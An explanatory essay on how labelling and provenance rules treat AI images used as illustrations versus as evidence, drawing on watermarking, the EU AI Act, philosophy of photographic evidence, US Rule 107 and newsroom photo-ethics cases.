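# Illustrative and Evidentiary AI Images in Labeling and Provenance Rules

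## Two uses of AI images and how they are marked

AI image generators produce pictures from written descriptions. People use some of these pictures as illustrations, like drawings or diagrams, and circulate others as if they were photographs, to show that something happened. Governments and social media companies now have rules on marking AI images, but these rules differ on how much a picture's use should matter.

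An AI image generator can produce a drawing of a small figure at a long, empty dinner table, which a newspaper prints above an opinion column about loneliness. The same generator can produce a photorealistic view of streets under brown water, which someone posts online with the name of a real town and a caption saying the flood happened yesterday. Readers of the column learn nothing false from the drawing, because the newspaper never claimed that the dinner took place. Anyone who trusts the flood picture will believe in damage that nobody saw. Should a rule on labels and other marks treat the two images alike?

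The flood picture has a close real counterpart, described in Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026). On 26 August 2026 a flash flood struck the Himalayan region along the border between Nepal and Tibet. By the next day social media users were sharing a before-and-after pair of pictures, which one Instagram post identified as Trishuli Bazaar, a Nepali town that the flood had hit. Staff at the fact-checking site ran the pair, and then each half separately, through Verify, OpenAI's tool for checking whether its own products made an image. The tool found a hidden watermark each time. The site also compared the pictures with street-level imagery of the real Trishuli Bazaar, a heavily built-up town on the inner curve of a river, and the terrain did not match.

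An evidentiary image, or record, is a picture that someone presents as evidence that a scene happened or a thing existed. An illustrative image explains, symbolises or decorates, and its publisher does not claim that the scene happened. It is openly illustrative if its intended viewers can tell at first sight that it is not a record, as they can with the dinner-table drawing. A photorealistic AI picture of the same lonely diner would still be illustrative, but not openly so.

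The EU's duties to mark AI content and to disclose deceptive fakes began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). On 2 December, Instagram tightened its own rule on realistic AI posts, as Sunnetci (2026) reported in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*.

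### Labels, watermarks, metadata and provenance data

Lawmakers use the terms for marking AI content loosely. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 bills and laws, 42 of them American and the other the EU's AI Act. Some used "watermarking" to mean one hidden technique, while others used it for every method of tracking AI content. The differences matter because each kind of mark reaches a different reader and is lost in a different way.

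A visible label is a notice that a viewer can perceive without any tool, such as the words "AI-generated" beneath a picture or an icon in its corner. It reaches people while they are looking at the picture, which no hidden mark does by itself. Its author can also choose the message, so a newspaper can print "illustration" where a platform would print "AI info". However, the label is easily lost when someone crops the picture or reposts it elsewhere. Fábrega and colleagues class the small ghost that Snapchat lays over images from its AI as a watermark, but it is also a visible label because anyone can see it.

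In this debate, a watermark usually means a signal hidden in the image itself. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview by the US standards agency, includes a very simple kind. A digital image stores the brightness of each pixel as a number, commonly from 0 to 255. Nobody can see the difference between 200 and 201, so a program can set the last binary digit of certain pixels to a fixed pattern, which a detector that knows where to look can later find. Compressing or cropping the file can destroy this mark. To make sturdier watermarks, developers train one machine-learning system to add a faint pattern to the image and usually another to recognise it. Google DeepMind's SynthID, the watermark in the Trishuli pictures, works this way.

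Even a robust watermark gives only a probable answer. Detectors sometimes find a mark that is not there or miss one that is, and NIST reports that researchers have repeatedly removed watermarks from images. Verify finds SynthID in images from OpenAI's tools, and Google's Gemini finds it in images from Google's, so a negative result from either is weak evidence about whether an image of unknown source is AI-generated.

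Metadata is information stored in the image file alongside the picture, such as the date, the camera model or the software that saved it. It can hold far more detail than most watermarks, but anyone with an editing program can change or delete ordinary metadata. A screenshot copies the picture but not its metadata, as LeeYouk points out in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026).

Provenance data records how a file was made and changed, and a digital signature makes that record hard to forge. The camera, generator or editing program writes the record, computes a short fingerprint of the picture and the record together, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the picture or any part of the record has changed since signing. The best-known standard, which users see as Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance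 and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes the Associated Press, Google, OpenAI, Nikon and Sony.

Signing metadata protects it against forgery but not loss, since a person can still delete the whole record. *SynthID-Image* (2025), a paper on the watermark of that name, gives this as a reason for putting provenance information into the image itself. NIST suggests using both a robust watermark, which is likely to survive as the image moves between platforms, and signed metadata, which provides the details to anyone who receives the image with its metadata intact.

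The hidden marks all record only where a file came from. LeeYouk notes that a valid C2PA signature supports a claim about the file's history without establishing that the content is accurate, and NIST warns that a clean technical record can create false trust when someone takes a genuine picture out of context. The drawing and the flood picture would carry the same watermark, because the generator adds it before anyone has written a caption. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) criticises turning a hidden signal into a visible "AI-generated" tag on an individual work that a person and a model made together. Somebody has to decide whether to add such a tag, and to which pictures.

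### Tool maker, publisher and platform

The maker of an AI tool can know for certain that an image came from its tool, because it is the one party present whenever the tool produces an image. The AI Act calls this party the "provider" and requires it to put a machine-readable mark (a signal that software can read, such as a watermark or metadata) on what its system produces. According to the European Commission, the duty also covers free tools, open-source systems, and companies outside the EU that put their tools on the EU market. In an example from the Commission's guidelines, someone generates deep fakes (roughly, AI content that would pass for authentic) for a personal Christmas card. The provider must still mark those images, even though the use is private. The provider cannot know whether a given picture will illustrate a column or appear in a false news report.

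The publisher does know, because it writes the caption. Under the Act, a publisher that uses the AI system is a "deployer" and must visibly disclose deep fakes. This duty falls on the organisation, not on its individual journalists or designers. A company that commissions an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether to use AI is not a deployer.

The Commission's list of cases excluded from the duty also includes individuals who make deep fakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. This leaves a large gap for pictures like the Trishuli pair, since anyone can post them. The gap is smaller for accounts that post disaster fakes as a source of income, because the guidelines treat any activity that brings a person regular economic benefit as professional.

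A platform can read an image's hidden marks, display a label, limit the image's reach or take it down. Under the AI Act, a platform that only carries other people's content has no labelling duty, though the Commission strongly encourages it to preserve the marks and labels that others have added. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) explains that the EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent markings on deceptive synthetic media among the measures the largest platforms can use to reduce systemic risks.

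Platforms label AI content unevenly. LeeYouk cites an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who uploaded content carrying standard provenance signals to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Only 61% of the uploads received a label, and the platforms commonly stripped the signals after upload. Platforms' reports to the EU suggest that they use removal more often than labels. In the "synthetic media" category of the EU's database, Sekwenz found about 130 million statements reporting removal up to late April 2026, and about 1.4 million reporting a label. These figures reflect how platforms file their reports, and they do not establish that platforms removed posts because AI had made them.

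### Origin and purport

The tool maker knows an image's origin, meaning whether it was made by a camera, a human hand, an AI model or a mixture of these. The publisher decides its purport, meaning what the image is supposed to be, given its caption and setting. Origin and purport vary independently, so there are four combinations.

| | Offered as a record | Offered as an illustration |
|---|---|---|
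| **AI-made** | The before-and-after pictures that users shared as Trishuli Bazaar | The dinner-table drawing above the column on loneliness |
| **Camera-made** | Reuters's photographs of the Trishuli area after the flood | A stock photograph of a man alone on a park bench, above the same column |

The park-bench photograph is genuine, but the newspaper uses the man in it as a symbol. He may have no connection to the column's subject, and readers understand that the column is not about him. A signed record from the camera would prove that the scene took place, but it would not help readers understand the column.

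Genuine footage can also mislead. In early September 2026, Atkinson's *AI content masquerades as Nepal flood disaster coverage*, a fact check for the Australian news agency AAP, examined pictures and clips that people were sharing as the Himalayan flood. Some were AI-generated, and the rest showed floods in other countries. Both kinds give viewers the same false belief, but a mark of AI origin could expose only the AI-generated ones.

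Not all AI-made records exaggerate a disaster. Full Fact's *Fake image of Nepal house goes viral* (2026) examines an AI picture of a house that had supposedly survived the flooding. Driver's November article *AI image attempts to cast doubt on Gaza flooding hardship*, also for AAP, examines an AI picture of a film crew around a flooded tent. After heavy rain had flooded thousands of tents in Gaza, people shared the picture as proof that the media had staged Palestinian suffering, so the fake record served to discredit true reports. The same picture would have been an illustration if a magazine had run it above an essay on propaganda, with a caption explaining that it was imaginary.

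Sekwenz argues more generally that what matters is whether AI changes the "communicative status" of content, which the use of AI alone does not settle. She also observes that a political image can mislead without any AI, if it is staged, edited or taken out of context.

### Three tests for a marking rule

Current rules and bills use three tests to determine when the duty applies, and these tests sort the pictures above differently.

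Under an origin test, the duty applies if an AI model made any part of the image. New York's A 7106, a bill that did not pass, covered any content that AI had produced or that included synthetic media. The dinner-table drawing and the fake Trishuli pictures would need a mark under this test, but the park-bench photograph would not. A generator can apply the test automatically because the result doesn't depend on the caption.

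Under a realism test, a picture needs a label if it could pass for a photograph. Instagram's December rule works this way. According to Fábrega and colleagues, Instagram's owner, Meta, also puts a visible mark specifically on photorealistic images made by its own generator. The Trishuli pictures need a label under this test and the drawing does not. A photorealistic AI version of the man on the bench would also need one, although the newspaper would be using him as a symbol in the same way.

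A deception test depends on what the audience is likely to believe. H 5450, one of the bills Fábrega and colleagues studied, covered only media that would lead a reasonable person to believe that someone had said or done something they had not. The EU's disclosure duty for publishers is broadly of this type. Of the three tests, this one is closest to purport, and it requires the most judgement, because someone has to weigh the caption, the setting and the audience. The EU's version also applies only to content that AI has generated or manipulated, so it does not cover real footage of an old flood in another country, even if many people mistake it for footage of Nepal.

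## What makes a picture evidence

Applying a deception test requires judging whether viewers will take a picture as proof that something happened. Philosophers have offered two explanations of why a picture can be evidence. On the causal account, a photograph is evidence because the scene produced the image. On the testimony account, a picture is evidence because someone vouches for it. An AI picture of a flood was not produced by a real flood, so it cannot be evidence on the causal account, but it could be on the testimony account if someone vouched for it.

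### Photographs as traces of a scene

The boldest causal account is the philosopher Kendall Walton's *Transparent Pictures* (1984), which argues that people who look at photographs of their dead relatives literally see those relatives, much as they might see a distant ship through a telescope. Walton set three conditions for seeing through a picture. First, the picture must depend on the scene, so that a smile in place of a frown would have changed it. Second, that dependence must not pass through the maker's beliefs. Third, the things viewers confuse must really be alike. Someone may mistake a photographed pear for an apple, whereas a reader of a description is more likely to confuse "pear" with "bear".

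The condition about beliefs separates photographs from drawings. Suppose an explorer comes back from the jungle with sketches and photographs of a dinosaur. Anyone persuaded by the sketches is relying on the explorer's belief that a dinosaur was there. The camera would have recorded the animal whatever the explorer believed.

Cohen and Meskin (2004), in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, kept the idea of dependence but rejected the claim about literal seeing. A mirror image changes as the viewer moves, so it carries information about where the object is in relation to the viewer. A photograph looks the same wherever its owner takes it, so it lacks that information, but it does carry information about how things looked. They explain "information" with a thermometer. The reading carries information about its own room because a change in that room's temperature would change the reading.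 It carries no information about the room next door, even if that room is equally warm, because the match is an accident.

An accurate painted portrait also depends on how its subject looks, yet few people would treat it as they treat a photograph. Cohen and Meskin attribute this to the way viewers sort pictures. Viewers recognise a photograph as a photograph and believe that photographs are generally informative, but they class the accurate portrait with paintings, many of which are not informative. Bird illustrations in a field guide form a trusted type of their own, and Cohen and Meskin accept that birdwatchers rightly use them as evidence. They conclude that the special standing of photographs is contingent, and that a different history of use could have produced a different ranking. Image generators make this sorting less reliable, because viewers class a photorealistic AI picture as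 a photograph although it lacks the dependence on a subject's looks that earned photographs their trust.

Catharine Abell argued in *The Epistemic Value of Photographs* (2010) that this left something out, because people usually know that court drawings are drawn from life and still value a photograph of the same trial more. She traced the difference to two properties. A process is reliable if it would not easily have produced a wrong picture. A picture is rich if many of its details depend on the scene, down to the shape of a single hair. Someone who wants to know whether a galloping horse ever has all four hooves off the ground mainly needs reliability, while a detective looking for clues in a crime-scene photograph needs richness too. Abell thinks cameras are reliable largely because manufacturers expected customers to want accurate pictures. By her measure, an image generator has almost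 no reliability about floods, since it will draw one in any town on request. Its pictures are detailed but not rich in her sense, because none of the details depend on the town.

Don Fallis used a graded notion of information to explain what deepfakes do to genuine recordings. Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, borrowed it from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, and Cavedon-Taylor, in *Deepfakes*, a survey of the philosophical debate, sets it out as follows. A signal R carries the information that S is true if and only if

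P(R given S) > P(R given not S),

and it carries more information as R becomes likelier under S than under not-S. Some invented figures make this concrete. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a certain town flooded last night. If it did, there is a 90% chance that a convincing video of the flood appears online, and if it did not, a 1% chance. Someone who sees such a video should be about 91% sure of the flood. Now let cheap generators raise the chance of a video without a flood from 1% to 30%. The viewer should then be only 25% sure, even if the video in question is genuine.

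Fallis compares genuine video to a coral snake, whose stripes become a less reliable sign of venom as harmless mimics multiply. In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022), Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga use the same comparison to argue against him. If mimics became too common, predators would stop avoiding striped snakes and the stripes would no longer protect any of them, so mimicry limits itself. The two also argue that photographs stay reliable because fakes take effort, societies punish the harmful ones, and most people have an interest in informative pictures. Image generators have since removed most of the effort. Punishment and shared interest remain, and labelling rules are an attempt to strengthen them.

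### Pictures that someone vouches for

If a speaker takes back a statement, listeners lose their reason to believe it. The philosopher Richard Moran, whom Cavedon-Taylor quotes, argues that photographs are different, because a picture of a park keeps all its value as a document even if the photographer turns out not to be offering it as a true record. This seems to be a strong reason to distinguish photographs from testimony.

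Megan Hyska's distinction between showing and telling in *The politics of past and future* makes the contrast easier to apply. Showing relies on evidence that would persuade the audience even if they distrusted the person offering it, while telling relies on their trust. Leading a friend to the window to look at a sunset is showing. Drawing your brother to convince a friend that he has red hair is telling, because your friend has to trust that you drew him accurately. Photographs have long allowed people to show things that happened far away, but Hyska argues that the distinction depends on what audiences believe others can fabricate. As people learn that anyone can generate a realistic picture, someone who presents a genuine photograph ends up only telling.

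Trust already mattered in the nineteenth century, when photographers could retouch negatives and combine exposures. Professional norms against doing so helped keep photographs credible. Cavedon-Taylor reports two arguments that build on this history. Joshua Habgood-Coote holds that anyone who learns from a photograph depends on a group of people following shared rules, such as those newsrooms developed. Keith Raymond Harris argues that deepfakes threaten "bare" footage much more than footage from an appropriate source, and that the new burden falls mainly on news organisations deciding what to broadcast.

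AI images count as testimony even when they look like photographs. Pierini (2023), in *Deepfakes and depiction*, observes that a photograph depicts whatever was in front of the camera, whereas a deepfake depicts whatever its maker intended. A viewer who can't tell which kind of picture they are seeing can't tell how to interpret it.

This matters beyond the individual picture because recordings also make other testimony more reliable. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) describes two ways this happens. Sometimes a recording corrects a false statement. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until he had to hand over a 1972 tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry. More often, Rini argues, people are careful about what they say because they might be recorded. She fears that both effects will fade once the public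 distrusts every recording. If people believe a video only when they trust the person who posted it, they can't use it to check that person's claims.

The causal and testimony accounts fit together. A photograph can be better evidence than someone's word because it depends on the scene. But a viewer looking at a phone cannot check that dependence, and has to rely on someone's assurance that a camera was there and that nobody changed the result. Content Credentials written by a camera are one such assurance, because the signature gives the viewer a reason to believe that a scene caused the picture.

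### Four cases

**An AI image that matches a real event.** Suppose someone asks an image generator for a picture of a flooded main street, and by chance the result matches in every detail what a camera there would have recorded that morning. On the causal account, the picture is not evidence, because it would have been the same if the street had been dry. The thermometer carries no information about the room next door for the same reason. A viewer who believes the picture has a true belief by luck.

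In *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* (2023), Taylor Matthews argues that viewers may lack knowledge even when a video is genuine. Cavedon-Taylor recounts Matthews's example of a radiologist who reads a healthy patient's scan correctly, unaware that a hacker has added fake tumours to the others in the batch. The radiologist is right by luck, but the scan does depend on the patient's lungs, whereas the generated picture of the street depends on nothing in the town. A resident could still look at the picture and confirm that the street was like that, but the evidence would then be the resident's word, which the picture would express unusually exactly. It would be correct to label the picture "AI-generated" but not "false".

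The artist's beliefs and skill shape every line of a courtroom sketch, so Walton's condition about beliefs appears to rule it out. Cohen and Meskin count some courtroom illustrations as carrying information in the same way as photographs, because a different scene would have led to a different drawing. Abell adds that professional norms and the fear of losing work make court artists more reliable than most people who draw. The testimony account easily explains why a sketch can be evidence, since a newspaper offers it as a record of the hearing and readers accept it on the word of the artist and the paper. Because a sketch doesn't look like a photograph, a rule that applies only to photorealistic pictures would not cover a fabricated one.

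**A real photograph can have a false caption**, as when people shared pictures of foreign floods as pictures of the Himalayan one. Each picture is still causally linked to the flood it recorded and is good evidence of that flood, but it is no evidence for the caption's claim. Abell imagines that a Hollywood studio staged the pictures of the first moon landing. They would be excellent photographs of a film set, but it would be a mistake to take them as proof of a landing. Even an honest recording can mislead about how much it covers. Rini mentions a theory that the first shot in John F. Kennedy's assassination came before Abraham Zapruder started filming, and that investigators wrongly assumed his film included every shot. To judge what a picture proves, a viewer therefore needs to know which scene it recorded, as well as that it recorded one.

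Suppose ten people saw a collision, and a designer generates a photorealistic image from their descriptions and corrects it until all ten agree that it is right. On the testimony account, the image is evidence, perhaps strong evidence, because ten people vouch for it. But each of them vouches only for what they noticed. The generator filled in the reflections, the licence plates and the faces at the windows without any information from the collision, so a detective couldn't rely on the image to reveal a clue that the witnesses missed. The image also can't correct the witnesses if they are all wrong, which is the role Rini assigns to recordings.

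Archaeologists have faced a milder form of this problem. Hausken (2024), in *Photorealism versus photography*, cites researchers who worry that people take a photorealistic reconstruction of an ancient site as the truth about the past, when it is only one possible version. She also cites the information scientist Isto Huvila, who thinks the style of the image matters less than whether the audience can tell which parts are certain. Viewers would learn much more from the caption "based on ten witness accounts" than from "AI-generated".

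### "Evidentiary" as a description of use

In all four cases, whether a picture is evidence depends on what it is meant to prove. A bird illustration is a record of plumage in a field guide and a decoration on a tea towel. The word "evidentiary" describes how a person uses a picture. The claim is usually in the caption, but the setting can also imply one. A picture at the top of a news report implies that what it shows happened, while the same picture on a novel's cover does not.

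A picture can be offered as evidence without being good evidence. Users presented the fake Trishuli pictures as a record, which made them evidentiary images even though they were worthless as proof. The causal and testimony accounts explain how much weight a picture deserves once someone has offered it as a record. Neither these accounts nor a realistic look determines whether anyone has made that offer. As an essay in the photography magazine *Aperture* puts it, viewers' desire for realism "should not be confused with a hunger for evidence".

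Defining evidence by use is difficult because the use can change while the picture stays the same. Hausken describes AI images that Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative outlet Bellingcat, posted in March 2023 to visualise what press coverage of Donald Trump's expected arrest might look like. Within days the pictures had nearly five million views, and *The Washington Post* was covering them as an example of how AI can spread falsehoods. The post presented the pictures as illustrations, but anyone could repost them without the explanation.

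### Rule 107 and the courtroom

Lawyers show juries diagrams, models and computer animations that help explain a case without serving as proof, and judges used to disagree about how to treat them. Since 1 December 2024, Rule 107 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, which apply in US federal courts, has covered these "illustrative aids". Under the rule, a court "may allow a party to present an illustrative aid" at any point from opening statements to closing arguments.

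The text of the rule does not define "illustrative aid," but the drafting committee published an explanatory note with it. The committee wrote that the term "is used instead of the term 'demonstrative evidence'" because courts had interpreted the older term in different ways. According to Glover, Patel and Yu (2025), in *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts*, the committee wanted to separate aids from demonstrative evidence and from summaries of long records. North Dakota adopted a version of the rule in March 2026, and North Dakota Courts' *Rule 107. Illustrative Aids* (2026) defines an aid as something that a party presents "not as evidence" but to help the jury, or the judge in a trial without one, follow the proof or the lawyers' reasoning. Under this definition, whether a presentation is an aid depends on how a party offers it, not on how it was made.

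The same chart can fall under either of two rules, depending on its use. If a lawyer offers it to prove what thousands of invoices contain, it is evidence, and Rule 1006 on summaries applies. If she uses it to help the jury follow an accountant's testimony, it is an aid under Rule 107. Maley's *Here's how to adjust to new Federal Rule of Evidence 107* collects early rulings that treat moving pictures the same way. In one case, a party asked the court to admit videos or else accept them as "demonstrative evidence", and the judge treated the second request as one to use them as non-evidentiary aids. In *Johnson*, a California case from December 2024, the judge excluded an animated slide presentation on which two experts had relied, but let the parties use individual slides if they first laid a proper foundation for admitting them or for using them under Rule 107.

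Under Rule 107, a judge keeps out an illustrative aid only if the dangers of unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury, undue delay or wasting time *substantially* outweigh its help in understanding. John Marshall Law School (2024) notes that this wording follows Rule 403, the general rule for excluding relevant evidence, and heavily favors allowing aids. Under Rule 403, though, the judge weighs the dangers against an item's power to prove something.

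Under Rule 107(b), an illustrative aid "is not evidence and must not be provided to the jury during deliberations" unless all parties consent or the court finds good cause to order otherwise. When practicable, the aid must still go into the trial record so that a higher court can examine what the jury saw.

AI-made pictures need no separate category under this scheme, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Enters the Courtroom With New Rule Governing Illustrative Aids* (2025) treats them like any other aids. The reconstruction of the collision could go before a jury as an aid, with a witness explaining that it matches what she saw. If a lawyer offered it as proof of what happened, it would have to satisfy the rules for evidence, including the requirement to show that it is what the lawyer claims. A witness with knowledge can often establish this for an ordinary photograph. Starling Lab (2026), a Stanford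 research group, reports a concern that witnesses might mistakenly authenticate a deepfake this way, and notes that judges can respond by reading the existing rule more strictly, as a minority already do.

### Public media without a judge

Some of this approach transfers easily to newspapers and social media. A publisher, like a lawyer, can decide whether it is offering a picture as proof or as explanation, and can say so. A separate category for illustrations also need not exempt them from scrutiny. Under Rule 107, courts keep out an animation that would badly mislead the jury even though it is not offered as evidence, and a magazine's photorealistic illustration can mislead readers in the same way. The limit on using aids in jury deliberations addresses a risk that also exists outside court. A lawyer or witness explains the aid during the trial, but in the jury room jurors could treat it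 as one more exhibit. An illustration similarly loses its explanation when someone crops off the caption and reposts it.

Courts have safeguards that social media feeds lack. A party showing an illustrative aid must identify it as one, opposing lawyers have good reason to object, and a judge rules on the dispute. Someone who posts a picture of an invented flood faces none of these checks before strangers see it. A judge also knows who the audience is and can withhold the aid while they deliberate. A public image has no fixed audience, and its viewers have no set time for reaching a decision. Platforms could not review every upload as closely as judges review the few aids in each trial.

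Even in court, advance disclosure of illustrative aids proved hard to require. The published draft of Rule 107 required lawyers to give notice of their aids unless they had good cause not to. According to committee minutes from the U.S. Courts, commenters objected that lawyers create some aids on the spot and that notice could expose their preparation. The committee left the matter to individual judges, warning, as quoted in *Trial Magazine*, that early disclosure "may improperly preview witness examination or attorney argument". Disclosure is less of a problem for a newspaper, which can print the word "illustration" when it publishes the picture.

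## How news photography separates records from illustrations

News organisations worked out rules for altered and invented pictures decades before AI image generators. These rules let a newspaper publish a picture of something that never happened, as long as readers do not mistake it for a news photograph. Newsrooms disagree more about how far an editor may change a genuine photograph and how plainly they must tell readers that a picture is an illustration.

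### The wording of the rules

The National Press Photographers Association (NPPA) represents news photographers in the United States. Its code, reproduced in CUNY's *Photo Ethics*, includes the rule that "Editing should maintain the integrity of the photographic images' content and context" and bars photographers from manipulating images "in any way that can mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects". According to iMediaEthics' *NPPA has specific ethics code for digital photography*, the association approved a separate statement on digital manipulation in 1990 and added it to its bylaws in June 1995. The NPPA restated the principle in January 2026, when it objected to the White House's manipulation of journalistic images. That statement, quoted in PetaPixel's *NPPA ‘Emphatically Opposes’ White House’s Manipulation of Journalistic Images* (2026), rules out altering a photograph's content "in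 any way that deceives the public".

This rule allows edits that deceive nobody, so editors have to judge what viewers will believe. The Associated Press (AP), which supplies pictures to news outlets worldwide, leaves less to judgement. The content of an AP photograph "must not be altered in Photoshop or by any other means". Staff may crop a picture and make modest adjustments to its tones. They may use the cloning tool, which copies one part of a picture over another, only to remove dust and scratches. They may not add or remove anything else, or even correct red eyes.

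Other agencies fall between these positions. The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, reports that Getty allows photographers to remove red eye but prohibits "extreme" changes to colour or light. AFP, the French agency, bans pictures that someone has "staged, manipulated or edited to give a misleading or false picture of events". AP's rule is easier to enforce because an editor can compare the published file with the original without guessing what readers will think. The rule also bans harmless changes, a drawback AP accepts to keep the rule clear.

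Neither approach covers pictures that nobody offers as photographs. For those, the usual source is the Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Code of Ethics*, a voluntary set of principles. The 1996 version told journalists to "Label montages and photo illustrations" and to label any re-enactment that a story needed. The 2014 version shortened this to "Clearly label illustrations and re-enactments", which widened the duty. The 1996 wording concerned pictures that readers could confuse with photographs, but the 2014 wording, read literally, also covers a pen drawing above a column.

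SPJ's members approved another revision of the code in October 2026, with 93% in favour. SPJ Colorado's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026) lists AI and machine-generated content among the subjects the revision addresses. Columbia Journalism Review's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) reported in August that the drafting committee had left out the term "AI" because it did not want the code to date quickly. ABC News' *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026) quotes the line the draft used instead: "Journalists are ethically responsible for their work, regardless of tools and technologies used." Under this approach, an editor who misleads readers with a generated picture has done the same wrong as one who misleads them with a doctored photograph.

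AP's policy on AI images bars staff from using generative AI to add anything to a photograph or remove anything from it. The Markup's *Trump, Kate, and a Misplaced Shark* quotes the rest of the policy, under which AP will not transmit AI images that are "suspected or proven to be false depictions of reality". The policy makes an exception for an AI illustration or artwork that is the subject of a news story, provided the caption clearly labels it. This lets AP show readers a controversial AI picture, but it doesn't cover generating a picture to decorate an article on loneliness.

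### News photographs, photo illustrations and illustrations

Newsrooms sort pictures into three classes, including news photographs and illustrations. A news photograph is a record that a camera made at the event, and strict editing rules apply to it. In an illustration, such as a drawing, painting or cartoon, the artist may invent whatever the subject requires.

A photo illustration is a picture that an artist builds from photographs, or stages for the camera, to make a point. The picture at the top of The Markup's article on fake images is a typical example. A designer overlapped five photographs, marked one "Fake", put a warning triangle on another and crossed out a third. The credit names him as the maker of a "photo illustration" and then lists the photographers. Nobody would mistake this collage for an ordinary photograph, so the credit mainly tells readers who did the work. When a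 photo illustration is less obviously artificial, readers may need the credit to know what kind of picture it is.

The line between records and illustrations is less clear in some kinds of photography. The Conversation describes posed portraits as a grey area, since the press lets photographers direct their subjects but still expects no retouching. Fashion and celebrity magazines routinely retouch photos. Readers can allow for this if they know the magazine's habits, but not if they come across the picture elsewhere.

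### Four altered news pictures

*National Geographic* put Gordon Gahan's photograph of camels walking in front of the Giza pyramids on its February 1982 cover. The photograph was horizontal and the cover vertical, so the magazine's staff used a computer to move one pyramid closer to another. They presented the result as an ordinary cover photograph. The editor, Wilbur Garrett, defended the change by comparing it to moving the photographer a little to one side.

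Garrett argued that a camera could have taken the picture, even though none had. His case resembles that of a generated street scene that happens to match a real flood, but it is weaker because he could not point to a viewpoint from which the cover was accurate. Moving far enough to bring the pyramids together would also have changed the camels' positions against them. The magazine later disowned the practice. *How We Spot Altered Pictures* (Goldberg, 2016), an editor's column for its readers, has a subheading about why its editors will "never move the pyramids again".

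Brian Walski, a staff photographer for the *Los Angeles Times*, made a similar change while covering the Iraq war. Near Basra in March 2003, he took a series of pictures of a British soldier directing civilians to take cover. On his laptop, he combined one frame in which the soldier's gesture was striking with another in which a man carrying a child stood in a better position. He sent the result to his editors as a single news photograph, and the paper ran it on its front page. Staff at the *Hartford Courant*, which had also published it, noticed that some of the people in the background appeared twice.

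Walski admitted combining the frames to improve the composition. He told colleagues that his judgement had failed after a long, hot and stressful day and that he had no excuse. The *Los Angeles Times* dismissed him, printed both original frames beside the composite, and told readers that its policy forbade altering the content of news photographs. The composite shows a gesture and a man's movement coinciding when they did not, and the meaning of a picture of a soldier facing a civilian can depend on that timing. Someone could still argue that readers learned nothing important that was false, since the soldier, the man and the child were all there and the frames were taken moments apart. A rule like AP's forbids the composite whether or not that argument is right.

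Adnan Hajj, a freelance photographer who covered the 2006 conflict between Israel and Hezbollah for the news agency Reuters, altered pictures in ways that changed what readers would conclude about the war. That August he sent a picture of Beirut after an Israeli air strike in which he had darkened the smoke and copied parts of it, making the damage look greater. Bloggers spotted the repeated patterns in the smoke. Reuters then found that he had altered a second picture, of an Israeli F-16 over southern Lebanon. The jet had dropped one flare, a device that draws missiles away from an aircraft. Hajj had copied it to make three, and the caption described them as missiles.

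Hajj denied meaning to deceive anyone. He said he had been trying to remove dust marks and had made mistakes in poor light. Dust removal is one of the few uses of the cloning tool that agencies permit, but it does not explain extra columns of smoke or extra flares. Reuters stopped working with him and withdrew all 920 of his pictures from its database, including those in which nobody had found a fault. If a photographer has faked two pictures, an agency cannot easily show that the rest are sound, and it sells that assurance along with the pictures.

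The most recent of these cases involved a portrait of Catherine, Princess of Wales, with her three children, which Kensington Palace released on 10 March 2024 and credited to Prince William. It was the first official picture of her since her abdominal surgery in January, and her absence had caused much speculation. Viewers soon noticed that part of Princess Charlotte's sleeve was missing and that other details did not line up. AP, AFP, Reuters and Getty withdrew the picture. Agencies do this by sending their customers what The Conversation calls a "kill order", which stops distribution at once.

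The princess apologised the next day and said that, like many amateur photographers, she sometimes experimented with editing. *Delete a background?* (Hajela, 2024), an AP report on the affair, compares this kind of manipulation to a tap on a phone. Her explanation would have been enough for a picture in a family album. But the agencies had distributed the portrait as news, at a time when people wanted to know how the princess was, and The Conversation observes that even family portraits of public figures become historical documents. The agencies could not tell how much of the portrait the palace had changed, and withdrawing it did not mean they thought the scene was invented. AFP's head of news said afterwards that the palace was no longer a trusted source. Instagram blurred the picture and labelled it "Altered photo/video", but users could click past the label to see it.

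### Time's O.J. Simpson cover

Time magazine's cover of 27 June 1994 differs from the other four pictures because Time printed a notice that it was not an ordinary photograph. The cover showed O.J. Simpson, the former American football star whom Los Angeles police had arrested ten days earlier for the murders of his former wife and her friend. The police released his mug shot at two o'clock on Saturday morning, New York time. According to Time's *To Our Readers* (1994), a column by the managing editor, James Gaines, the magazine already had a painting of Simpson by Greg Spalenka and plenty of photographs. Gaines prepared these as covers and also gave the mug shot to Matt Mahurin, an artist who worked on photographs with a computer, who had a few hours to make a portrait from it.

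The Seattle Times' *Time Magazine Draws Fire For `Manipulated' O.J. Cover* (1994) reported that Mahurin had darkened Simpson's skin and stubble, blurred the contours of his face, and lightened the background to heighten the contrast. The Moscow Times' *Time Magazine's O.J.* noted that he also made the police identification numbers smaller. *Newsweek* ran the unaltered mug shot on its cover the same week, and newsstands displayed the two magazines side by side.

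Some critics objected to any alteration of a news photograph. John Durniak, a former photo editor of Time, held that a picture becomes false the minute someone touches it. Others objected to what this alteration suggested. Benjamin Chavis, who led the civil rights organisation NAACP, said the cover portrayed Simpson as "some kind of animal", and Sheila Stainback of the National Association of Black Journalists asked why he had to be darker. Several critics thought the cover made a man awaiting trial look guilty.

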